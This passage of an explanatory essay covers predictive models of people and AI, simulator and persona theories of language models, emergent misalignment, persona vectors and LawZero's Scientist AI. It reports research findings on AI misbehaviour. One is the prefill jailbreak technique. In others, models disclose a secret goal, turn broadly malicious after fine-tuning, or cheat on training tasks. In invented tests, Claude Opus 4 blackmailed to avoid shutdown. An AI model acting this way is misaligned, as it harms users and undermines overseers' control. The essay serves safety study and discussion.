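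Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on a study in which participants guessed the choices of human and artificial players in economic games. Centaur guessed correctly 64% of the time for human players but only 35% of the time for artificial ones. Human participants had shown the same pattern, so Binz and colleagues count the failure as a sign that Centaur resembles people. It is also a reason not to rely on models fitted to human behavior when forecasting AI systems.

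#### Does Centaur model cognition?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reply that it models behavior but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict that result as easily as the real one. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human thought and behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions.

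Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. They took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with one to answer "J" every time. A model that understood this instruction would have stopped predicting normal human choices. Centaur got worse, but it still predicted those choices better than the specialized models did. On two of the four tasks, this was true even when it was given only the list of earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in people's answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

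Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader check on smaller models that they had trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, the models lost only 16% of what they had learned when the instructions were removed, which fits Liu and Ding's result. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the predictions fell below chance on average. So the models do use the content of the task, and past choices alone are enough only in some experiments. Even so, Oh and Gobet use such models to estimate how much of people's behavior is predictable, not as theories of the mind.

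The critics' complaint is fairly reassuring about steering, because if Centaur predicts people well without reproducing their thinking, then accurate prediction doesn't always require a simulated mind. Oh and Gobet's results on model size also suggest this. With enough trainable weights added, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Eight models of different sizes all gave people's choices a probability of between 58% and 60%.

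On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, however, the same eight models ranged from 36% to 45%, and the larger ones did clearly better. The smallest models are therefore least reliable in new situations, where people would most want a forecast. The experiments are also a mild test, since participants choosing between slot machines have little reason to mislead whoever is predicting them. Nobody has shown what these networks compute internally, so good predictions from a small model suggest but don't prove that it isn't running a detailed simulation.

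#### Predicting particular people

Psych-101 doesn't track people across experiments, so Centaur can't learn how a person's habits carry over from one to another. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 choices from 591 people who each took part in several of twelve tasks. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's behavior in another. The gains were small. For slot-machine games, when the earlier behavior came from a different kind of task, the new model assigned people's choices a probability of 46%, compared with 44% for Centaur.

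Language models predict a person's answers better when they have a richer record of that person. Researchers have built "digital twins", models that receive a long record of one person's answers and then reply in that person's place. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports on a collection with more than 500 answers per person. Its twins predicted 72% of new answers, which is about 88% of the rate at which people match their own answers when asked the same questions twice. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects that the researchers looked for. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), twins of chief financial officers also did best when they had the person's past answers, and predicted poorly for executives who were new to the survey. According to the paper, the results don't show whether a twin copies the executive's thought process.

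*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that the extra training used to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant consistently made models match human choices less well, and that the gap is growing in newer models. Being a capable assistant and being a good predictor of people therefore seem to be different skills, which gives some support to building a predictor separately.

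### Predicting agents more capable than the predictor

The chess rating worked because the question was only who would win. If a predictor could tell the club player in advance every move the engine would make, he could play those moves himself and beat anyone the engine can beat. The predictor would therefore need chess skill equal to the engine's, however it acquired that skill. Similarly, predicting exactly how an expert hacker will break into a computer system requires finding the weakness the hacker will use. A coarse model can't answer such questions precisely, because the predictor has to plan as well as the agent does.

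This is a serious objection to relying on coarse models, because one proposed use of the Scientist AI is to check the actions of powerful AI agents. A predictor can be skilled at planning without having a goal, and an honest one could find the hacker's method simply because someone asked for it. But the reassuring claim that nothing inside the predictor can devise a strategy would no longer be true.

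An agent that knows about the check makes the problem harder, since it will take the predictor into account when it chooses its plans. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict one another, so each has to consider what the other expects it to do, and so on without end. The paper proves that idealized agents can reach consistent predictions if their hypotheses include the true account of the whole situation, themselves included. A predictor that uses only coarse models of a more capable agent doesn't meet that condition.

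The difficulty is smaller when the predictor can see the plan. A guardrail checks another system's proposed action before allowing it, so it only has to judge the action, which is often easier than finding it. A club player can often see why a grandmaster's winning move works, even if they could never have found it. But sometimes the harm lies in later steps that the agent hasn't revealed, and the guardrail would have to work those out itself.

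Otherwise, the predictor can give a coarse forecast or decline to answer. Chess gives a rough measure of how much information a coarse forecast loses. If a position has thirty legal moves, a predictor that knows only the engine's rating has to treat them as equally likely, which leaves 4.9 bits of uncertainty about each move. A weaker player who can rule out nine moves in ten, as in Dennett's estimate, reduces that to 1.6 bits. Over forty moves, the totals are 196 bits and 63 bits, while someone running the engine has no uncertainty. The coarse forecast still predicts the result almost as well, and that is all someone needs to decide whether to bet against the engine.

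Declining to answer also makes a system less useful. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating how far the network's probabilities might be off, and using a stricter limit where the uncertainty is large. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. It estimates 0.4% for an agent's complicated plan, but it can't follow all the steps, so the true figure could be as high as 5%. With a stricter limit to allow for that uncertainty, the guardrail blocks the plan. If most such plans are harmless, it will block a lot of useful work, especially by the most capable agents, whose plans are hardest to follow.

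Training also won't keep a predictor's forecasts coarse by default. Training that rewards accurate probabilities rewards any reduction in uncertainty, so it encourages a network with spare computing power to learn the engine's moves as well as its results. The designers would have to keep forecasts coarse deliberately, by limiting the computation or refusing certain questions. Coarse forecasts seem reasonable for deciding whether to let an agent act, but they are much less satisfactory for a security team that needs to know which weakness an attacker will exploit.

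### Could a simulated person suffer?

Detailed simulations raise a separate ethical worry. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might have experiences. A system that ran millions of such simulations to answer questions, and deleted each one afterward, could then cause suffering on an enormous scale. Bostrom called this "mind crime". A simulated patient could be in pain without steering any of the system's answers. Nobody knows how much detail a simulation would need to have experiences. A chess rating surely doesn't have them, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a network does while it predicts, word by word, what a frightened person will say.

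## How characters in a language model come to steer its text

A character can steer an answer without having a detailed mind. If a system's task is to write whatever comes next and a salesman seems to be speaking, a rough sketch of a salesman is enough. Language models have this task, so they are the best place to observe a modeled agent's aims determining an output.

### Simulator and simulacrum

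A language model begins as a network trained on a large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To write, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) calls this arrangement a simulator and the characters who speak in its text simulacra, terms that had become popular on an AI safety forum the year before. In this account the simulator has no beliefs or goals, but a simulacrum can behave as if it had them, and the same network will write lines for a miser and then for a philanthropist.

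The paper illustrates the idea with a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model asked to think of an object gives consistent answers without having picked one. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If asked to generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. The model doesn't choose a speaker at the start. Many candidates fit the opening of a text, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

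### Three sentences from a salesman

Suppose the doctor's question, "Does this migraine drug work?", appears on a web page and a language model has to write the reply. The writer might be a pharmacist on a health forum or the manufacturer's representative on a promotional site. From the page's wording, the model gives the pharmacist a probability of 0.7 and the representative 0.3. In this simplified example with invented numbers, each sentence is either promotional or balanced. The representative writes a promotional sentence 80% of the time and the pharmacist 20%.

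The chance that the first sentence is promotional is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.38. If the random draw produces a promotional sentence, the program adds it to the page, and the model then treats it as evidence about who is speaking. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the speaker is the representative rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, so a second promotional sentence is more likely than the first was.

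| Sentence | Probability of the representative beforehand | Chance of a promotional sentence | Probability of the representative after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Second | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Third | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

After three sentences, the model is writing almost purely as the representative. Those sentences give no new information about the drug or the web page, because the model wrote them itself. If it had happened to sample three balanced sentences instead, the representative's probability would have fallen below 1%.

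On average this feedback favors neither speaker, so over many long replies the representative ends up speaking in about 30% of them, which matches his starting weight. But within any one reply, a few random draws push one speaker's weight close to 1. Some programs always take the most likely continuation instead of drawing at random. A small initial lead then decides every reply, so a representative who started with a weight of 0.55 would speak in all of them.

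A real network keeps no such table, and it has far more than two candidates. Still, users often exploit the feedback. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a common way to get forbidden help from an assistant, which is to write the first words of its reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you". A speaker who has begun that way usually goes on to help, so the model does too. In one test, someone began a reply for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 with a half-finished thought about hiding its secret goal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips", the stock example from stories about AI takeover. Nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded a wish for paperclips, so Marks and colleagues infer that the model chose a secret goal that would suit an AI character.

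### What "taking over" means

When people say that a character has taken over a language model, they can mean only that the character's goals govern a long stretch of the output. The representative doesn't fight the pharmacist for control, he can't change the network's weights, and he doesn't carry over into a new conversation.

The character can still do harm without leaving the text. The doctor may prescribe the drug. If a program carries out whatever the text requests, the character can also send emails or move money. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a person swindled by a role-played character loses real money.

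They also suggest how to expose a deceptive character. For example, a model might play a crooked car dealer with two customers, one who knows only a car's mileage and one who knows only its age. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so anyone who plays both customers and compares his answers will catch him. This resembles the rough check for steering.

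### The Waluigi effect

An assistant's makers try to make the model speak as a helpful, honest character, either by describing that character or by training the model to play it. A 2023 forum post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, conjectured that this makes the opposite character easier to bring out. (Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games.) One of its arguments is that honesty and politeness take many bits to specify, but once a model has those concepts, specifying a dishonest, rude character takes only a few more bits, because it reverses them. A model can also learn the pattern from fiction, where a rule stated early on usually gets broken and heroes tend to meet their opposites.

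The post also conjectured that long conversations drift toward the bad character and stay there. A villain can pretend to be polite, so polite sentences fit both characters, but one hostile outburst rules out the polite one. The evidence was a number of published conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never turned friendly again. People published those conversations because they were startling, so they don't show how often this change happens.

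Commenters on the post tested the argument with a simple probability model. Suppose the good character always says A, the bad one says A or B with equal chances, and each starts at 50%. Every A then doubles the odds in favor of the good character, and the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%. Another commenter replied that a language model reads only a limited stretch of text. If it sees only the last ten outputs, the bad character's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will come eventually, and once the bad character has said B, he may have no reason to go back to A. At that minimum probability, the first B takes about two thousand outputs on average. But if the model sees the last hundred outputs, the minimum is about 1 in 10³⁰, and current models can read whole books at once. The post's author conceded that flips "aren't inevitable".

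The argument still holds for a bad character who behaves perfectly until he meets a particular trigger, because no amount of good behavior before the trigger is evidence against him. Whether training for good behavior makes such characters more likely is a separate question. In reply to the post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect* argued that it shouldn't for traits that are simple and already present in the training text. Some experiments that OpenAI ran for another purpose are relevant here.

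### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they made 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions and had another model grade the replies for malice and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while training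 on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Marks and colleagues explain this as inference about a speaker. Training a model to give a certain reply makes it give more weight to characters who would reply that way. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably careless, malicious or joking, and such people behave badly elsewhere too. The inference resembles the one drawn from the salesman's three sentences, except that training stores the conclusion in the network's parameters, so it outlasts the conversation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) summarizes work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. That fits a preference for short descriptions,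 since "malicious" is shorter than "malicious, but only about code".

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from a technique called inoculation prompting. Researchers train on the same insecure code but change the request so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. The model learns to write practically the same code but no longer becomes broadly misaligned. With the changed request, the code is evidence only that its writer follows instructions.

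Wang and colleagues also ran their experiments on versions of the models without safety training. If training a model to be harmless made the opposite character easier to bring out, the safety-trained versions should have turned bad more readily. With ordinary fine-tuning, both versions turned bad about equally. With reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and rewards it accordingly, the safety-trained versions turned bad less. Neither result supports the Waluigi effect, although the experiments didn't test for a character that appears only when triggered.

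In the reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers. The reward was a single score, so this training showed it no text by a malicious writer, but it still became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy persona" or playing "AntiGPT".

### Persona features and persona vectors

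To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after bad training and strengthened each one in the original model. Of the ten features that affected misalignment most, the top one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

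The feature also gave early warning of misalignment, becoming more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad. At that level, the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. It appeared in them when 25% of the training answers were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar result by starting with a trait rather than searching for one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their method, called persona vectors. The model answers questions under instructions to be, say, evil, and again under instructions to be the opposite. Subtracting the average internal activity under the second instructions from the average under the first gives a vector for the trait. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, subtracting it weakens the trait, and measuring it shows whether a model is drifting.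 Marks and colleagues report that the vectors that respond to an instruction to be evil also shift when training makes a model evil. An evil character described in the prompt and one inferred from training data therefore seem to act through the same representation.

They also describe an "Assistant Axis" that other researchers found in several models, with the usual helpful assistant at one end. The axis exists even before a model is trained as an assistant, when it represents helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can push a model away from the assistant end, and its behavior becomes correspondingly less like an assistant's. This is the closest researchers have come to directly observing one character give way to another mid-conversation.

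Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for features in four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. When they strengthened a single feature in a well-behaved model, it gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the features' origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

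### Replications and failures to replicate

Researchers have reproduced the basic effect in models of different sizes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Rao, Gong and colleagues found the same effect in the smaller Qwen2.5-14B in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026).

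Claims about how easily the damage can be undone are much less certain. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code brought it almost back to normal. Rao and colleagues at first found that their model recovered after 40 examples of good financial advice and then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. They also found no consistent link between bad behavior and the abrupt internal shifts that earlier work had reported.

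Recovery can also be incomplete, with the misaligned character reappearing in a kind of context that ordinary tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. When an added coding instruction made the context resemble the original training, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

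A persona may not explain the whole effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which the results depended on the training method. When they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, the model shifted toward the misaligned persona, and blocking that shift reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same data did not produce the shift. In a full fine-tuning run, pushing the model away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because the training overcompensated. So models seem to become misaligned in more than one way, and the experiments with small sets of added weights may make the persona look more important than it is.

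The effect is also uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers afterwards. This fits the view that fine-tuning brings out associations the model already had.

Nearly all these experiments use deliberately incorrect text written by a model. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

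### Stories about AI

If assistants draw on characters from their training text, then text about AI should matter most, because an assistant's training establishes early on that it is an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different selections of text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in risky situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

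The models then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI would do, each with one good and one bad option. The artificial documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions.

| Training text about AI | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
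| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to situations they didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the increase from 45% to 51% could partly reflect a weaker preference either way, and the increase disappeared on the other questions. The drop after removing text about AI is better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm.

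All the models then received the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model first trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one first trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the bad examples also ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because training can more easily correct behavior that a model has already learned to recognize.

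Anthropic has applied the idea to its own products. In an earlier test with invented scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to fix this. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. The Next Web (2026) reports that the remedy included new stories in which AI characters face similar pressure, refuse to blackmail anyone and explain their reasons. Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero for blackmail on that test. The remedy works on the test, but this doesn't settle whether science fiction was to blame, because good examples could have worked whatever the cause.

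### Whose goals are they after reinforcement learning?

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, in which a network first learns to portray many characters, and later training as an assistant selects and refines one of them. Most of what the assistant does then follows from that character's traits. The main rival view is that heavy reinforcement learning turns the network into an inner optimizer with its own goals, and that the friendly character is just a way of achieving them. People often picture such a network as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a smiling mask.

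Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior even when there is no character to imitate. Networks that began with random weights and saw no human games have learned to play Go and chess better than any person. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to models before reinforcement learning, and warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacrum might break down afterward.

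Marks and colleagues expect characters to survive because reusing them is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. An assistant's training consists almost entirely of conversations in which a knowledgeable, decent person could have given the desired replies, and the network can already portray such a person. In one study, fewer than 1% of the features in a trained assistant were new. Marks and colleagues also report that viewing the assistant as a character predicted its behavior as well as ever during 2025, when companies greatly increased reinforcement learning. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and they think it could change.

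In their most interesting test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who says he will flip a coin to choose the assistant's task. Heads means a harmless question about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to complete the user's message, not reply to it. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across fifty versions of the test, while the network Claude was made from gave each side about 50%. So the assistant's preferences had shifted a prediction about something other than the assistant's own words. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, or the assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters it writes. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but either way it is a small, measured case of steering in a forecast.

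An intermediate possibility is that training teaches the network when to switch characters. Suppose a model is rewarded for being knowledgeable but also for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar. Or it could play a well-informed character most of the time and switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. That second character would be honest in saying it doesn't know. The user would still be misled, and studying the characters' motives wouldn't reveal why.

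Which view is right affects which remedies will work. If the goals belong to a character, better examples and descriptions should change them. Some evidence suggests this holds even under reinforcement learning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes work at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then became more generally misaligned. Documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being a bad AI eliminated the wider misalignment. Ordinary safety training was less effective, because the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. The character picture therefore still explains a good deal about current models. But it is least secure for the kind of training that developers are expanding fastest, and Drake and Eberstadt's results are a reason not to rely on it alone.

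### What carries over to a system that explains data

The Scientist AI would have to infer who is speaking, just as a language model does, but it would use the conclusion differently. Suppose three promotional sentences about the migraine drug lead to the conclusion, with a probability of 0.96, that the manufacturer's representative wrote them. For a language model, this makes a fourth promotional sentence likely. The Scientist AI would treat the sentences as things someone said and give them little weight as evidence that the drug works, because the representative would have written them whether or not it did.

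The feedback would be harmful in either system, because a system that treats its own guesses as outside evidence becomes more confident without learning anything. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which prevents the most direct form of this feedback, but its answers could still return if people published them and the system later read them as data. The Explainer is also more at risk than the Predictor of being steered by a character if it writes long arguments, since the character could start steering partway through one. The Predictor would then have to judge the resulting argument neutrally.

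The Predictor's design leaves out the task of continuing text, which requires a language model to write as some character, whose aims then shape what it writes. The Predictor only has to give the probability that the drug works, so it can average over the pharmacist and the representative without speaking as either of them. But this depends on how people build and use it. If its makers start from an existing language model, the network will already contain the characters, and the makers would need to check that its probabilities no longer depend on which character seems to be speaking. A user can also turn the finished Predictor back into a language model by repeatedly asking how likely each possible next sentence of a document is, sampling one according to those probabilities, and adding it to the document.

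## Treating text as evidence that someone spoke

A language model trained on the sentence "this drug works" becomes more likely to write it. The Scientist AI's designers want their system to learn from that sentence only that a particular person wrote it, which is true even if the drug is useless. Their main protection against characters that steer answers is therefore to change the training data.

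### Communication acts and facts

Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record in the data. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something at a certain place and time, but not that the statement is true. They call sorting the data this way "epistemic contextualization". In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio called it a "truthification pipeline" because it turns sentences that may be false into sentences that are certainly true.

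For example, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The system would store that the Society's FAQ stated this in 2025, rather than storing it as a fact about the Earth. Whether the claim is true would be a separate hidden variable. The Predictor should give the claim a negligible probability because it conflicts with nearly all the other data.

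Text that makes no claim is also treated as evidence that someone spoke. For example, "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which is either true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true, but they can all accept a record that someone called torture wrong. A web page that tells AI systems to ignore their previous instructions becomes a record that somebody wrote those words, so LawZero expects such tricks to be much less effective.

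Ordinary text counts as a communication act by default. Bengio applies this even to claims in scientific papers, so a drug trial's published conclusion would be a communication act, while the patients' measured outcomes could be factual observations. But the boundary isn't entirely clear. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer", although neither is a direct measurement or a mathematical proof. Someone has to decide which scientific conclusions are secure enough, and later evidence can't correct a mistake, because Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of a statement the system has accepted as certain.

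Nobody has published a working method for this sorting. The 2026 paper lists requirements that contextualization must meet and gives no finished algorithm.

### A hidden variable for every claim

Suppose the data include the record "On 3 March, the manufacturer's representative said that the migraine drug works." During training, the Explainer may propose that she earns a commission, and it must propose that the drug works. The Predictor estimates how probable each proposal is, and how probable her remark would be depending on which proposals are true. Training then adjusts these estimates until together they account for the record as well as possible.

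The compulsory variable exists because verified facts are scarce outside mathematics and the sciences, so without it the Predictor would practice factual questions almost entirely on measurements and proofs. When the Predictor learns from a record of someone saying that a drug works, the variable means it also has to estimate whether the drug does work.

A user can then ask the system to predict what the representative would say ("Would the representative say that the drug works?") or ask about the hidden variable itself ("Does the drug work?"). The answer to the first question is a probability close to 1. Bengio compares asking this kind of question to using an ordinary language model. With the second kind, the system should not answer as she would, because her goals can affect the answer only by helping to explain her remark. The better her commission explains the remark, the less evidence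 the remark gives that the drug works.

### Three sellers and one trial

In an example with invented numbers, the system gives the drug a 50% chance of working before it sees any evidence. An independent trial then finds no benefit, which would happen 20% of the time if the drug works and 90% of the time if it doesn't. Multiplying each of these by the starting 50% gives 0.10 and 0.45, so the probability that the drug works falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 0.18.

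Three sellers now say that the drug works. A system that ignores their motives might treat them as candid observers, who would say this 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Each statement multiplies the odds by four, so the three together multiply them by 64. The odds rise from 2:9 to 128:9, which is a probability of 0.93.

A system that models the sellers' motives might give a 90% chance that all three are following a company script that praises the drug whether or not it works, and a 10% chance that they are speaking candidly.

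P(all three praise it | it works) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.951

P(all three praise it | it doesn't work) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.901

The odds rise by a factor of only 1.06, and the probability goes from 0.18 to 0.19.

| Sellers who praise the drug | Probability that it works, motives ignored | Probability that it works, motives modeled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 10 | Over 0.9999 | 0.18 |

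When the manufacturer sends three sellers, the first system's answer moves by 75 percentage points and the second's by less than one. Sending ten works even less well on the second system, because ten candid people would rarely agree so completely, and a script easily explains the agreement.

The explanation has to include the shared script. If the system gave each seller a separate 90% chance of being biased, each seller's praise would still count as additional evidence, and the answer would reach 0.29 with ten sellers and 0.99 with a hundred.

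A predictor that models the sellers' motives can still learn from what they say. If one seller admits that the drug doesn't work, the script wouldn't produce that statement, so the admission lowers the odds that the drug works by a factor of four, exactly as it would coming from a candid observer.

The protection depends on the system recognizing the sellers as sellers. If they pose as patients and the system gives only a 10% chance that they share a script, three of them raise the answer to 0.54. People who plant data will try to hide their motives this way.

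### Is truth the shorter explanation?

The hidden variables work as intended only if the best explanations of what people say usually include whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues call this assumption "factual latent dominance" (a latent is a hidden variable). They argue that people's beliefs mostly come from the world, so one fact can account for many statements. Suppose 200 drivers report that a bridge is closed, and each report takes six bits to record if nothing explains it but only one bit if the bridge is closed. Adding the closure to the explanation might take 30 bits, but it shortens the record of the reports by 1,000 bits.

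But the hypothesis "everyone here believes the bridge is closed" would save the same 1,000 bits. The closure is the better explanation only if it also accounts for something else, such as the empty road or how the belief arose. Such evidence is easy to find for a bridge but harder to find for a popular misconception about diet, which people may repeat for generations without anyone measuring anything.

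Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training on contradictory text favors the truth. Krestnikov trained small networks from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability and divide the rest among all possible wrong solutions. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones gained no advantage in the main experiments, even in networks with about three billion parameters. When the false rule was also more common than the true one, by 60 to 40, the network preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

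Krestnikov also varied the length of a false rule by making it store between 1 and 64 constants. The share of correct solutions did not rise as the false rule got longer, though it should have if networks simply preferred the shorter account. Whether the network could learn to predict the errors mattered more.

This result suggests that agreement among statements can filter out scattered mistakes, at least slightly, but not a shared and consistent error. It isn't a test of the Scientist AI, because the networks had no source labels and no hidden variable for truth. Labels would help a system learn that different schools of thought follow different rules, but they wouldn't show which school is right. Running a program settles that for arithmetic, but many questions people care about have no equivalent check.

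### Factual questions without verified facts

The design also needs the factual form of a question to keep its meaning in fields where the training data contain almost no verified facts. A Predictor might learn what it means for a compound to be toxic from thousands of measurements, and then have to judge whether a minister lied about her reasons for resigning. Nobody can observe her reasons directly, so the data contain only what people said about them.

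Bengio and colleagues expect the meaning to carry over because language is compositional, so people understand new sentences from familiar words and the ways they combine. They also expect many kinds of evidence to keep the meaning fixed, which they call "semantic anchoring". A statement's probability has to fit with the probabilities of its paraphrases, its translations, the statements it implies and those that contradict it. They present this and the assumption about compact explanations as premises that need testing.

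### Experiments with source labels

No published experiment has trained a Predictor on contextualized data, and Bengio and colleagues leave that validation to future work. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on text with labels attached.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), the training text defined made-up names for famous people and marked each definition with one of two tags. Only one of the tags marked reliable definitions. The model then read new definitions and relied much more on those with the reliable tag when it answered questions, although nobody had told it which tag to trust. This is the most encouraging result for contextualization, because the model learned a source's reliability from its record and applied it to new claims.

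Labels on real web pages also help, but perhaps for a different reason. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it and found consistent gains in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the labels mainly helped the model learn which documents belonged together, which is less than learning which sources to believe.

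Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden structure behind a short prompt, but caught up on longer prompts. A user's question to the Predictor may well be short and have no source attached.

Two papers from October 2026 tested how finished language models weigh a source described in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. They were especially likely to accept a claim presented as the official result of a lookup tool. But in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, two models moved toward a source's answer to a multiple-choice question even when the prompt said that the source was right 0% of the time,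 which under Bayes' rule eliminates that answer. A stated reliability of 1% also moved the models more than 5% did.

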